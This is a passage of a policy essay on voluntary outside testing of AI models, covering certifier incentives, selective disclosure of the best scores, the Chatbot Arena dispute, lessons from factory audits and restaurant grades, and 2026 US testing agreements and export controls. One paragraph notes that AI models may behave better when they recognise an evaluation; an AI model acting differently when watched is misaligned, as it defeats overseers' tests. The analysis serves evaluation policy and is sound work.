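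The certifier stops there because informative tests reduce what it can charge. A confident seller is more likely to pass a test than a doubtful one. If the certifier offers doubtful sellers a cheap and informative test, confident sellers will want it too, and the certifier has to discount the contract meant for them to keep them from switching. But Celik and Strausz find that when information is valuable enough, high-quality sellers get a test that reveals their quality perfectly.

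An outside evaluator of AI is supposed to supply hard information, since the developer's beliefs already come from internal tests. A profit-seeking monopoly could supply too little of it. This result applies less well to NIST, which doesn't seek to maximise profit, or to a service with several competitors. It also assumes that everyone sees the seller's choice of contract and the test result, whereas Scale's 2025 offer let developers keep both private.

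Sellers may prefer vague results as well. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) conclude in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information to provide. *Coarse Grades* contrasts two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star shows only that an appliance met a standard, while the compulsory EnergyGuide gives the appliance's exact consumption and expected cost. Certifiers that award pass/fail labels typically keep the exact results confidential.

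Developers just below a pass mark have the most incentive to improve. Those who have passed gain nothing from further repairs, and those far below may not find it worth trying. DeMarzo and colleagues argue that a social planner could improve outcomes by raising the standard. For a safeguard test, that would mean setting the pass mark well above what most developers already achieve.

### Choosing the best of several scores

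A developer that can go to several evaluators can also publish only the best result. If ten evaluators each give an honest score with the same amount of random error, each score is right on average, but the highest overstates the truth by about 1.5 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the error). On a 600-question test like DualChem, the standard deviation is about two percentage points for a model with a true score of 50%. If the developer took ten separate tests of that size and published the best score, it could expect to report about 53%.

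The exaggeration grows with the number of scores, quickly at first and then slowly. The better of two scores is too high by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Larger tests reduce the exaggeration because they shrink the random error in each score.

Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, applied this reasoning to credit ratings issued before the 2008 financial crisis. In their theory, each agency gives an unbiased estimate of an asset's value, but the issuer can see several ratings and disclose only the most favourable. Issuers gain little from this when assets are simple, because agencies largely agree about them. When assets are complex, agencies disagree, and the published ratings become too generous even though each agency's estimate is unbiased. Skreta and Veldkamp point out that issuers had been paying for ratings since the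 1970s, so payment alone could not explain why the bias appeared when it did.

Results for AI models also differ between evaluators, particularly when they use different elicitation methods. If developers can shop for results, adding evaluators will make the published results more biased, as Skreta and Veldkamp find for ratings agencies. Lizzeri finds that competition can lead to full disclosure, but that result concerns what certifiers choose to reveal, whereas Skreta and Veldkamp allow the seller to discard ratings after seeing them. Competition between AI evaluators would be safer if each published everything it found. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider having investors commission the ratings, which removes the bias but could leave too few people willing to pay for any information.

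Selective disclosure misleads customers only if they don't know how selective it was. In another version of Milgrom's sales encounter, the buyer has time to take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst item he showed her. A customer who knows a developer took ten tests can similarly discount the published score. An evaluator could prevent a lot of deception just by publishing the number of attempts.

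### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute about selective disclosure in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users send a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical formula turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 developers.

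*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some developers had tested several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena without having to publish every score. Between January and March 2025, it counted 27 such versions from Meta, shortly before the release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google. The start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's later conference version, Meta then made one model public, which ranked second.

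Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment. Several of them worked at Cohere, a developer that competes in the ranking, and in March 2025 they submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling the site's operators. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

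The operators, who now call the site Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and that the gap was therefore statistical noise. They said their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as capacity allowed. They had helped Cohere test nine models before release in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. They also argued that choosing the best of several candidates is a legitimate use of a benchmark.

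Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, separates two reasons why the top version might score higher. It may be better, in which case customers benefit from the choice, or it may have received favourable votes by chance, in which case the score is misleading until new votes correct it. Singh and colleagues' simulation of the gain from private testing combined the two. Their figures are also inconsistent, because the summary of their results gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20. Arena estimated that chance alone adds about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as votes accumulate.

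The experiment with identical copies allows a rough check. Their scores had margins of error of about 21 points. If these were the usual 95% margins, one standard deviation was about 11 points, and a 17-point gap between two copies is unremarkable, as Arena said. But the best of 27 identical copies would then overstate its score by about two standard deviations, or 21 points. That is far below 100 points but larger than the 17-point gap, which had four other models in it. Luck alone could therefore have moved a model up several places on launch day, when the ranking gets the most attention.

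Arena promised to mark a score as provisional until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first replies did not address what he considered the main point, that developers could submit dozens of versions and quietly drop all but the best one. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. By Matthews and Postlewaite's reasoning, permanent publication might lead developers to test less, though that may do little harm here.

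The dispute also bears on whether testing changes what developers do, because a public score can give them a strong incentive to improve whatever it measures. Developers had no legal duty to use Chatbot Arena, yet some prepared many versions of a model for it. Singh and colleagues tested how much preparation could help by training a model on questions from the site. Raising the share of these questions in the training data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the site. Even so, a developer that wanted a better ranking would have had good reason to try such training.

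*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) uses a computer simulation to study whether charging for submissions favours aggressive submitters at consumers' expense. In the simulation, developers pay a fee for each submission and can publish the best of several attempts. Fees would discourage repeated attempts, but they would also raise the cost c that keeps small developers silent.

### When a repair pays

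Once a test has found a fault, the developer can compare the cost of repairing it with two benefits. A repair makes a harmful incident less likely, and it spares the developer the embarrassment of having an unrepaired fault made public. A developer that looks only at its own finances repairs the fault if

(fall in the probability of an incident × loss from an incident) + (chance of publication × loss of reputation) > cost of repair.

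Suppose a repair costs the developer $1 million and reduces by one percentage point the probability of an incident that would cost it $50 million. That reduction is worth $500,000, so the developer won't make the repair if the test result stays confidential. If publishing the unrepaired fault would cost the developer $2 million in lost business, the repair pays only if the chance of publication exceeds 25%.

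Responses have different costs, so the same fault may lead to a new filter but not to a delay. This table uses invented costs and assumes that each response would work equally well.

| Response | Cost | Chance of publication needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a filter | $0.4 million | None: it pays even if the result stays private |
| Make a larger repair to the safeguards | $1 million | More than 25% |
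| Retrain the model | $2 million | More than 75% |
| Delay the release by two weeks | $10 million | No chance is high enough |

With these numbers, level 2 responses should be common and level 4 responses rare, even if developers take every finding seriously. A delay would make sense only for a fault with much larger consequences. If the repair lowered the probability of an incident by 20 percentage points instead of one, the first benefit alone would be worth $10 million.

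The inequality also shows two ways an outside test can matter. It may give the developer a better estimate of the danger, or it may raise the chance that others find out. An internal test can improve the estimate just as well if it finds the same fault, so a confidential outside test changes the decision only when it finds something the company's own staff missed or underrated. Brundage and colleagues think such underrating is likely, because a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model may too readily judge its precautions sufficient. In the example, staff who believed the repair would lower the risk by only 0.1 points would value that benefit at $50,000, a tenth of its true value.

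Several recent papers apply game theory to AI audits. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) describes a game in which an auditor checks whether a company has removed the influence of deleted data from its model, a process called unlearning. Unlearning makes the model less useful, so the company has an incentive to do too little of it. The company weighs the model's usefulness against the chance of being caught, which would bring a fine and a forced correction. The auditor decides how many inspections to pay for, and neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

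The company's trade-off in the audit game resembles a developer's decision about whether to repair a fault, except that the company risks detection and a fine rather than publication and lost reputation. But the company can't refuse the audit. Under voluntary testing, a developer first decides whether to let the tester in at all, and one with a serious fault has the strongest reason to refuse.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* comes closer to voluntary testing when it asks how well audits enforce companies' safety commitments, given that a company may promise too much, too little or commit itself credibly. It suggests that its simulation could address this question, but does not attempt an answer. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that game theory has many potential uses in the study of AI evaluations, but warns that taking a simplified theory at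 face value may mislead practitioners. It recommends using such theories to check particular arguments that a system is safe.

The $50 million in the repair example covers only the developer's own losses. If an incident also did $500 million of damage to other people, the $1 million repair would save them $5 million on average, but a developer that didn't have to compensate them could still decide against it. Small companies are especially likely to ignore such losses. A company worth $3 million can lose no more than that, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth at most $30,000 to it, however much harm an incident would do.

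A higher chance of publication makes repairs more attractive, but it also makes developers less willing to submit. Suppose the developer in the example thinks there is a 30% chance that a test will find the $1 million fault. If the result is certain to become public, the developer will repair the fault first, at a net cost of $500,000 after allowing for the lower risk of an incident. Submitting the model therefore costs it $150,000 on average (30% × $500,000), plus the expense of the test. If customers don't think less of it for having no published result, the developer will submit only if a clean result, which has a 70% chance, would bring in more than about $214,000, whether from customers, a government contract or legal protection.

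## Experiments and field studies from other industries

A randomised trial could show whether publication does more to encourage repairs or to discourage submissions, which is impossible to work out from theory. An open service with more applicants than it can handle could choose whom to test by lottery, then compare what the two groups changed before release. If 30% of the untested group repaired their safeguards before release and testing raised this to 50%, the trial would need about 190 developers for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Chatbot Arena data that Singh and colleagues examined covered only 42 developers.

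The closest evidence comes from factories, restaurants and laboratory games. It helps show which parts of a testing scheme change behaviour: the tester's independence, publication, sanctions or better information.

### Polluting factories and their auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could pollute heavily must have an outside audit every year. The factory chooses and pays the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

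Before the experiment, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions for a reformed audit. They assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers tied pay to accuracy, so the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received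 35,000. The other 240 plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, while the independent checks found that only 56% were. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. The reform reduced false passes from 29% of readings to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants with reformed audits, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

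The effect on emissions was smaller and less certain. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants with reformed audits than at those in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.41. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution could have been due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and capping the highest 1% of readings lowered the estimated reduction to 0.11 standard deviations.

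The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Emissions can fall without more plants meeting the standard when readings start far above it. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere had an average reading of 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, against a legal limit of 30. A reduction of 0.21 standard deviations would lower that average to about 148, still nearly five times the limit.

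The dirtiest plants made the reductions, probably because of how the regulator used penalties. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit, so those plants had little to fear from an honest report.

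Independence and checking made the reports more accurate, and the threat of sanctions most likely led plants to cut emissions. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonuses as a package, so the experiment can't separate their effects. There is some evidence about the bonuses, because they started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution had declined for a year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began.

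Duflo and colleagues estimated that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, mostly by reducing harm from pollution. They describe these figures as far from definitive.

The experiment compared good audits with bad ones. Both groups had outside auditors, so it doesn't show what happens when a company goes from having no outside test to having one. But the old system shows that an outside test can be nearly worthless if the company being tested chooses and pays the tester. That arrangement also raises questions for AI evaluators.

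Participation was also compulsory on paper, but roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in a given year, and the reform didn't significantly change that. The researchers suspect that, under the old system, especially dirty plants were among those that didn't file. A voluntary service for AI developers should expect at least as much nonparticipation, since developers face no penalty for staying away.

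### Whether people notice silence

The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator, but a voluntary test often leaves disclosure to the developer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a simple laboratory game to test whether suspicion of silence forces people to disclose what they know, as the unravelling result predicts. A sender with private information could disclose it or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed.

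Senders disclosed favourable information but withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders disclosed nothing. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would respond, and those who expected receivers to be more trusting withheld more.

In the earlier example of five developers with models worth 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, suppose customers are mildly suspicious and value an untested model at 40. The developers whose models are worth 90, 70 and 50 publish. The other two stay silent and each receive 40, although their models are worth only 20 on average. The developer whose model is worth 30 would have published if customers had been properly suspicious, but it now gains 10 by staying silent.

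Receivers made this mistake when they didn't get repeated feedback about what silence meant. A buyer who is often disappointed by silent sellers may learn to distrust them. Such feedback is scarce for AI safeguards. A business may use a chatbot for years without learning that its filter is easy to defeat, because the people who defeat it don't tell the business and the resulting harm may fall on strangers.

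### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, county inspectors, who had scored restaurants for years, also began giving each one a card showing its hygiene grade. Some cities adopted a rule requiring restaurants to display the card in the window. Elsewhere, owners received the same card but could choose whether to display it.

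In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie could compare compulsory and voluntary display because cities adopted the rule at different times during 1998. They followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998 using inspection results and confidential tax records. They found no sign that the timing of adoption was related to the kinds of restaurants in each city, and bureaucratic delay seemed a more likely explanation.

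Jin and Leslie estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. They also found that a restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more than a B. The difference between the effects of compulsory and voluntary display on hygiene was statistically significant but quite small.

The small difference may mean that restaurants will disclose their grades voluntarily if they have a standard way to do it. But Jin and Leslie point out that owners in the voluntary cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon. That would have been reasonable, since by the end of 1998 about 80% of the restaurants in the sample were in cities that had adopted the rule. Expecting it would have given owners a reason to clean their kitchens before they had to display a grade.

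Even in the voluntary cities, restaurants had less freedom than AI developers do, because they could hide a grade but couldn't refuse an inspection. In the first quarter of 1998, about 85% of restaurants had no card because an inspector hadn't visited since the change. By the last quarter only 4% had none, so a diner who saw an empty window could be fairly sure that the owner had chosen not to show a card. In the earlier model of sellers who hide among the untested, sellers withhold results below a quality of 0.48 when 85% are untested, but only below 0.17 when 4% are.

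*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* is best known for another finding, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness. The fall mattered because inspectors might have become more lenient once grades affected restaurants' income, whereas fewer illnesses would be evidence that the kitchens really were cleaner.

The 20% reduction didn't hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader rechecked it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). They used more hospital data, collected new data on illnesses that must be reported to the authorities, and improved the original method. They also point to the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history. An outbreak can distort this kind of comparison because illness falls when it ends, whether or not restaurants change anything.

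Without the hospital result, there is still good evidence that publication affected grades and where people spent their money, but much weaker evidence that it made food safer. A study of AI testing could have the same problem if it assumed that better scores meant safer models. It would need an independent measure of harm, or at least a test that developers hadn't prepared for.

Information may also have less effect if buyers have to look for it. Jin and Leslie cite an earlier study of child care, which found that a free service telling parents about local providers' prices and standards had no effect on quality. Parents had to seek out that service, whereas diners could see a restaurant's grade in the window as they walked in. Most AI leaderboards are more like the child care service, because buyers have to look them up.

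Diners also largely agree on what they want from a hygiene inspection. Leslie told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that ratings might work less well for American health insurers, because some customers want the lowest cost and others want the best care at any price. He also warned that insurers might change their behaviour to earn a good grade even if the criteria were poor. Developers have a similar incentive when they prepare their models for a public ranking.

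### Responsible Care and ISO 14001

AI developers that volunteer for testing are more like companies that choose to join an environmental scheme than restaurants that must accept an inspector. Researchers have reached quite different conclusions about two such schemes.

The American chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, when public opinion of the industry was poor. The deadly gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had happened five years earlier. Members agreed to follow codes of good practice. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the programme to test two views of self-regulation. Supporters thought membership would spread better environmental practice, partly because companies tend to copy their peers. Critics thought companies would exploit the scheme if it had no explicit sanctions.

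The results supported the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism could overcome even strong pressure to conform, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

Lenox said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the chemical industry as a whole had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member that compared its emissions before and after joining would probably have seen an improvement and might have credited the scheme instead.

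ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management. To be certified, a facility must have procedures for identifying and controlling its effects on the environment, and an outside auditor must check them. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, Potoski and Prakash studied about 3,700 American facilities and found that certification improved compliance with government regulations. In *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, they also report that certified facilities pollute less and comply better on average, although the value of the ISO 14001 brand varies with the political and economic setting.

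| | Responsible Care, as first studied | ISO 14001 |
|---|---|---|
| What members undertake | To follow the industry's codes of practice | To run an environmental management system |
| Outside check | None required | An auditor, whom the member chooses and pays |
| Consequence of failing | No explicit sanction | No certificate |
| Whose reputation benefits | Largely the whole industry's | The certified member's |
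| Finding | Opportunism undermined the scheme | Joining improved legal compliance |

The obvious explanation for the difference is that a facility had to satisfy an outside auditor to get an ISO 14001 certificate, while a chemical company could join Responsible Care and carry on much as before. But an outside check alone doesn't guarantee an honest result. The Gujarat factories had outside auditors too, and Duflo and colleagues note that ISO 14001 auditors have the same conflict of interest, because the companies they audit choose and pay them.

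ISO 14001 and Responsible Care also differ in who gets the reputational benefit. Potoski and Prakash describe a voluntary scheme as a club whose good name benefits its members and can be withheld from everyone else. ISO 14001 fits this description because a facility without a certificate can't use the name. Responsible Care was meant to improve the reputation of a whole industry. Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails. Each company therefore has an incentive to leave the hard work to others. Poor performers also have a particular reason to join, because they gain the most from sharing the better performers' reputation.

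Some of the contrast may come from how the research was done. Companies chose whether to join either scheme, so well-run facilities may have been more likely both to seek ISO 14001 certification and to obey the law. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but can't remove it the way randomisation does. The outcome measured also matters. In Gujarat, average pollution fell while legal compliance barely changed, so two studies of the same scheme could disagree just because one measured pollution and the other measured compliance.

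Responsible Care later became stricter. Responding to the criticism, the industry told the Duke Chronicle that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care fulfil its promise. He thinks effective schemes need pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, clear and impartial checks on whether members comply, and a way to revise their rules as circumstances change.

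An AI testing service that keeps its results private has the same weakness as the original Responsible Care, because a developer can announce that it took part whatever the evaluator found. If the service published results or certified only the models that passed, customers could reward developers whose models did well. That would make the service more like ISO 14001, but its certificates would still be only as reliable as its evaluators.

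### What may not carry over to AI

Factories change slowly, so the Gujarat researchers could expect to find mostly the same boilers and drains when they returned about six months after the last audits. An AI developer may have replaced its model in that time. A bad test result could still influence the new model, but to detect this, a study would have to follow the developer across several models and separate the effect of the test from everything else that had changed.

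There are also settled ways to measure pollution. Gujarat limits particles from a boiler to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and the auditors and checkers used the same technology and standard procedures. Emissions vary from day to day, but an auditor whose readings are consistently lower than the checkers' is probably careless or dishonest, so the researchers could tie pay to accuracy. In AI testing, two honest evaluators can get consistently different scores for the same model because one is better at eliciting its capabilities. If a service paid them to agree, they might both adopt the weaker method and underestimate what the model can do.

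Many AI tests, including DualChem, also have no agreed equivalent of a legal limit. The regulator in Gujarat knew which plants were ten times over the legal limit and could punish them first. Before sanctions could work that way for AI, someone would have to decide what counts as a serious violation.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because there were plenty of auditors. In the first year, 42 audit firms were active, and they offered more capacity than the researchers needed. The researchers could also use engineering colleges to check the auditors, because the colleges would never audit the same plants themselves. If only two or three organisations can competently test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, random assignment gives little protection against a lenient evaluator, and finding someone else to check that evaluator's work may be difficult.

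Having few evaluators could be an advantage, because auditors in a concentrated market may have more reason to protect their reputations, as Duflo and colleagues note. But they add that, judging by recent American experience, even very concentrated markets don't reliably produce accurate reports without regulatory oversight.

AI models may also recognise when they are being tested. The Gujarat plants had a simpler advantage, because they knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution controls that day. The checkers came unannounced, so they could see how a plant ran on an ordinary day. A surprise test would be less useful if the AI model behaved better whenever a question looked like part of an evaluation. Two independent evaluators using similar questions could then agree and both be wrong. The closest equivalent to an unannounced visit would be to examine what the model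 does in ordinary use, but that would require records of real conversations, which the developer holds and may have promised customers to keep private.

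## What laws, contracts and government agreements offer those who submit

A developer that submits a model to the US government mostly gets information about that model and a closer relationship with officials. It gets nothing as easy to advertise as a factory's ISO 14001 certificate or the A grade that a Los Angeles restaurant could hang in its window. The published terms attach no penalty to refusing, but lawyers disagree about whether developers are really free to refuse, because the government has other ways to put pressure on them.

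### The agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect instructions from the Secretary of Commerce and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Those partnerships included the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which a government spokesperson described as "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

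The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release, and to do related research with the developers. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that had not been released. Developers supply some versions with reduced safeguards or none. These need especially good security because they would be more useful to a thief than the versions on sale.

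Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments, where officials could use questions based on secret knowledge of weapons or software flaws. The developer might then learn that its model did something dangerous but not exactly what, which would make the fault harder to fix.

In return, NIST offers shared information, help with "voluntary product improvements" and a main point of contact in government. Its announcement doesn't mention payment, a certificate, protection from lawsuits or quicker approvals, or any penalty for declining. Since the improvements are voluntary, a developer can leave even serious reported faults unfixed without breaking the announced terms.

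The public can't easily tell when that happens. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. A developer with a good result can't count on the government to publicise it either. By November 2026 CAISSI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press (AP) in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared this could lead officials to alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others thought it might bring the centre more money and prominence.

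### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, amid concern that new models could find and exploit software flaws faster than before. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a second route to government testing. It covers only a model's ability to hack, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it.

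As a first step, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, and the government's civilian cyber defence agency must develop a classified benchmark for "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold. NIST also keeps its questions secret, but it publishes descriptions of its tasks and how it scores them. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that, under the order, developers may not know in advance whether their models would reach the threshold.

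A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the government has to share its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", that it has no deadline for answering, and that a developer would have little chance of challenging the decision. In October the Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), criticised the NSA for both setting the standard and judging models against it. The federation proposed bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, to catch mistakes.

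In the third step, early access, the developer of a covered model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners". The 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, which may be well before the public launch. If partners were due to receive a model on 1 September and the public on 1 October, the government could start work on 2 August. That would be much better than the 10 to 14 days' notice that Dave Kasten said evaluators often get. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the wording. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days.

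Early access may cost the developer almost nothing if its engineers can use the month to finish other work. If the finished model sits idle instead, the 30 days would cost about $21 million, based on the invented figure of $10 million for a two-week delay.

The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The stated purpose is to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, which elsewhere in the order includes rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Early access could benefit a partner's business as well as its security, and Ropes & Gray expect the choice of partners to affect competition. The Federation of American Scientists found no established criteria for choosing them.

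Section 3(c) bars anyone from reading these provisions as authority for a compulsory licence or for government clearance before release. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* explains that developers keep control over when they launch. The order refers to confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property, but nobody can use it to enforce a right against the government. A developer whose model leaked from a government computer would have to rely on a separate contract or another law.

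Developers that take part may get closer cooperation on security, but the Congressional Research Service expects them to face more probing questions about how they built and trained their models. It also warns that a government store of sensitive model details would be a target for attackers. A separate clearinghouse for software flaws could give participants useful warnings, but Ropes & Gray notes that a court might later order the release of what companies shared there.

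A high score on this benchmark brings more scrutiny. The law firm Wilson Sonsini considers a model with the designation a strong candidate for export controls, although Section 3(c) doesn't mention them. A developer that suspects its model is good at hacking therefore has a reason not to request testing. A developer with a weaker model could request it safely, but would gain little from learning that the model falls below a secret threshold.

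### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that the voluntary framework was complete and had met its 1 August deadline. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes an official as saying talks on the next steps were under way. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later, the Federation of American Scientists was still working from the order, which has no public definition of a covered model.

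The purpose of keeping the test questions secret is obvious, but the reason for keeping the terms of participation secret is less clear. A developer can't weigh the benefits and drawbacks of taking part without knowing who will handle its model, what it will be told afterwards, and whether it can withdraw. The largest developers may have learned some of this in private talks, but a ten-person company has only the June order to go by. The order sets no minimum size for participants, but it doesn't guarantee that the government will have time for all of them.

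### Export controls on a developer with an agreement

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a compulsory power to direct Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both for all customers, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it.

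According to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's reaction to concerns about the release of Fable 5. The official thought the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

The government ended the suspension in stages, allowing Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to selected government organisations again on 26 June and lifting the controls on both models on 30 June. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that negotiations had brought "significant progress". He also wrote that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on protocols and standards for security assessments. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited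 an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models when he withdrew the controls, meaning the risk of their reaching people who shouldn't have them.

Anthropic's testing agreement with the government, in place since 2024, did not protect it from controls. The official's complaint was about how Anthropic dealt with a problem, not about a refusal to be tested. The largest developers may therefore face controls mainly for failing to satisfy the government after someone finds a fault. That gives them a reason to fix faults, but it could also make them less willing to show officials a faulty model.

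Restricting a release counts as level 3 on the response scale. The government ordered the suspension, so it isn't evidence that voluntary testing leads to such responses.

### Two readings of "voluntary"

Ropes & Gray sum up one reading of the order as "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow." If most large developers take part, those that stay out may face informal pressure and reputational damage. Participation can also become a standard of care, the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable company. After an incident, a victim's lawyer might ask why a developer skipped a test that all its competitors took.

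Reports from Washington partly support this reading. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republication of CNBC's story, adds that the administration had asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. In December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer, described a Senate bill that would require approval before release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration already did.

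WilmerHale read the same order as giving the government no power to require a test or veto a release. In the firm's view, the framework relies instead on incentives to take part. A White House official likewise told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve companies' releases. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part.

WilmerHale have the better reading of the text, but the text doesn't limit the government's other powers. Besides export controls, Wilson Sonsini mention the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration used to demand information from model developers. A company that depends on exports, government contracts and officials' goodwill could reasonably decide that refusing is too risky. However, the evidence that this has happened is weak. It consists mainly of anonymous accounts and one unpublished directive,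 and none of it describes a developer that suffered for turning down a test.

The pressure also depends on a developer's size. Officials have little reason to threaten a ten-person company and may never have heard of it. Under the order, such a company really can refuse, and it has little obvious reason to agree.

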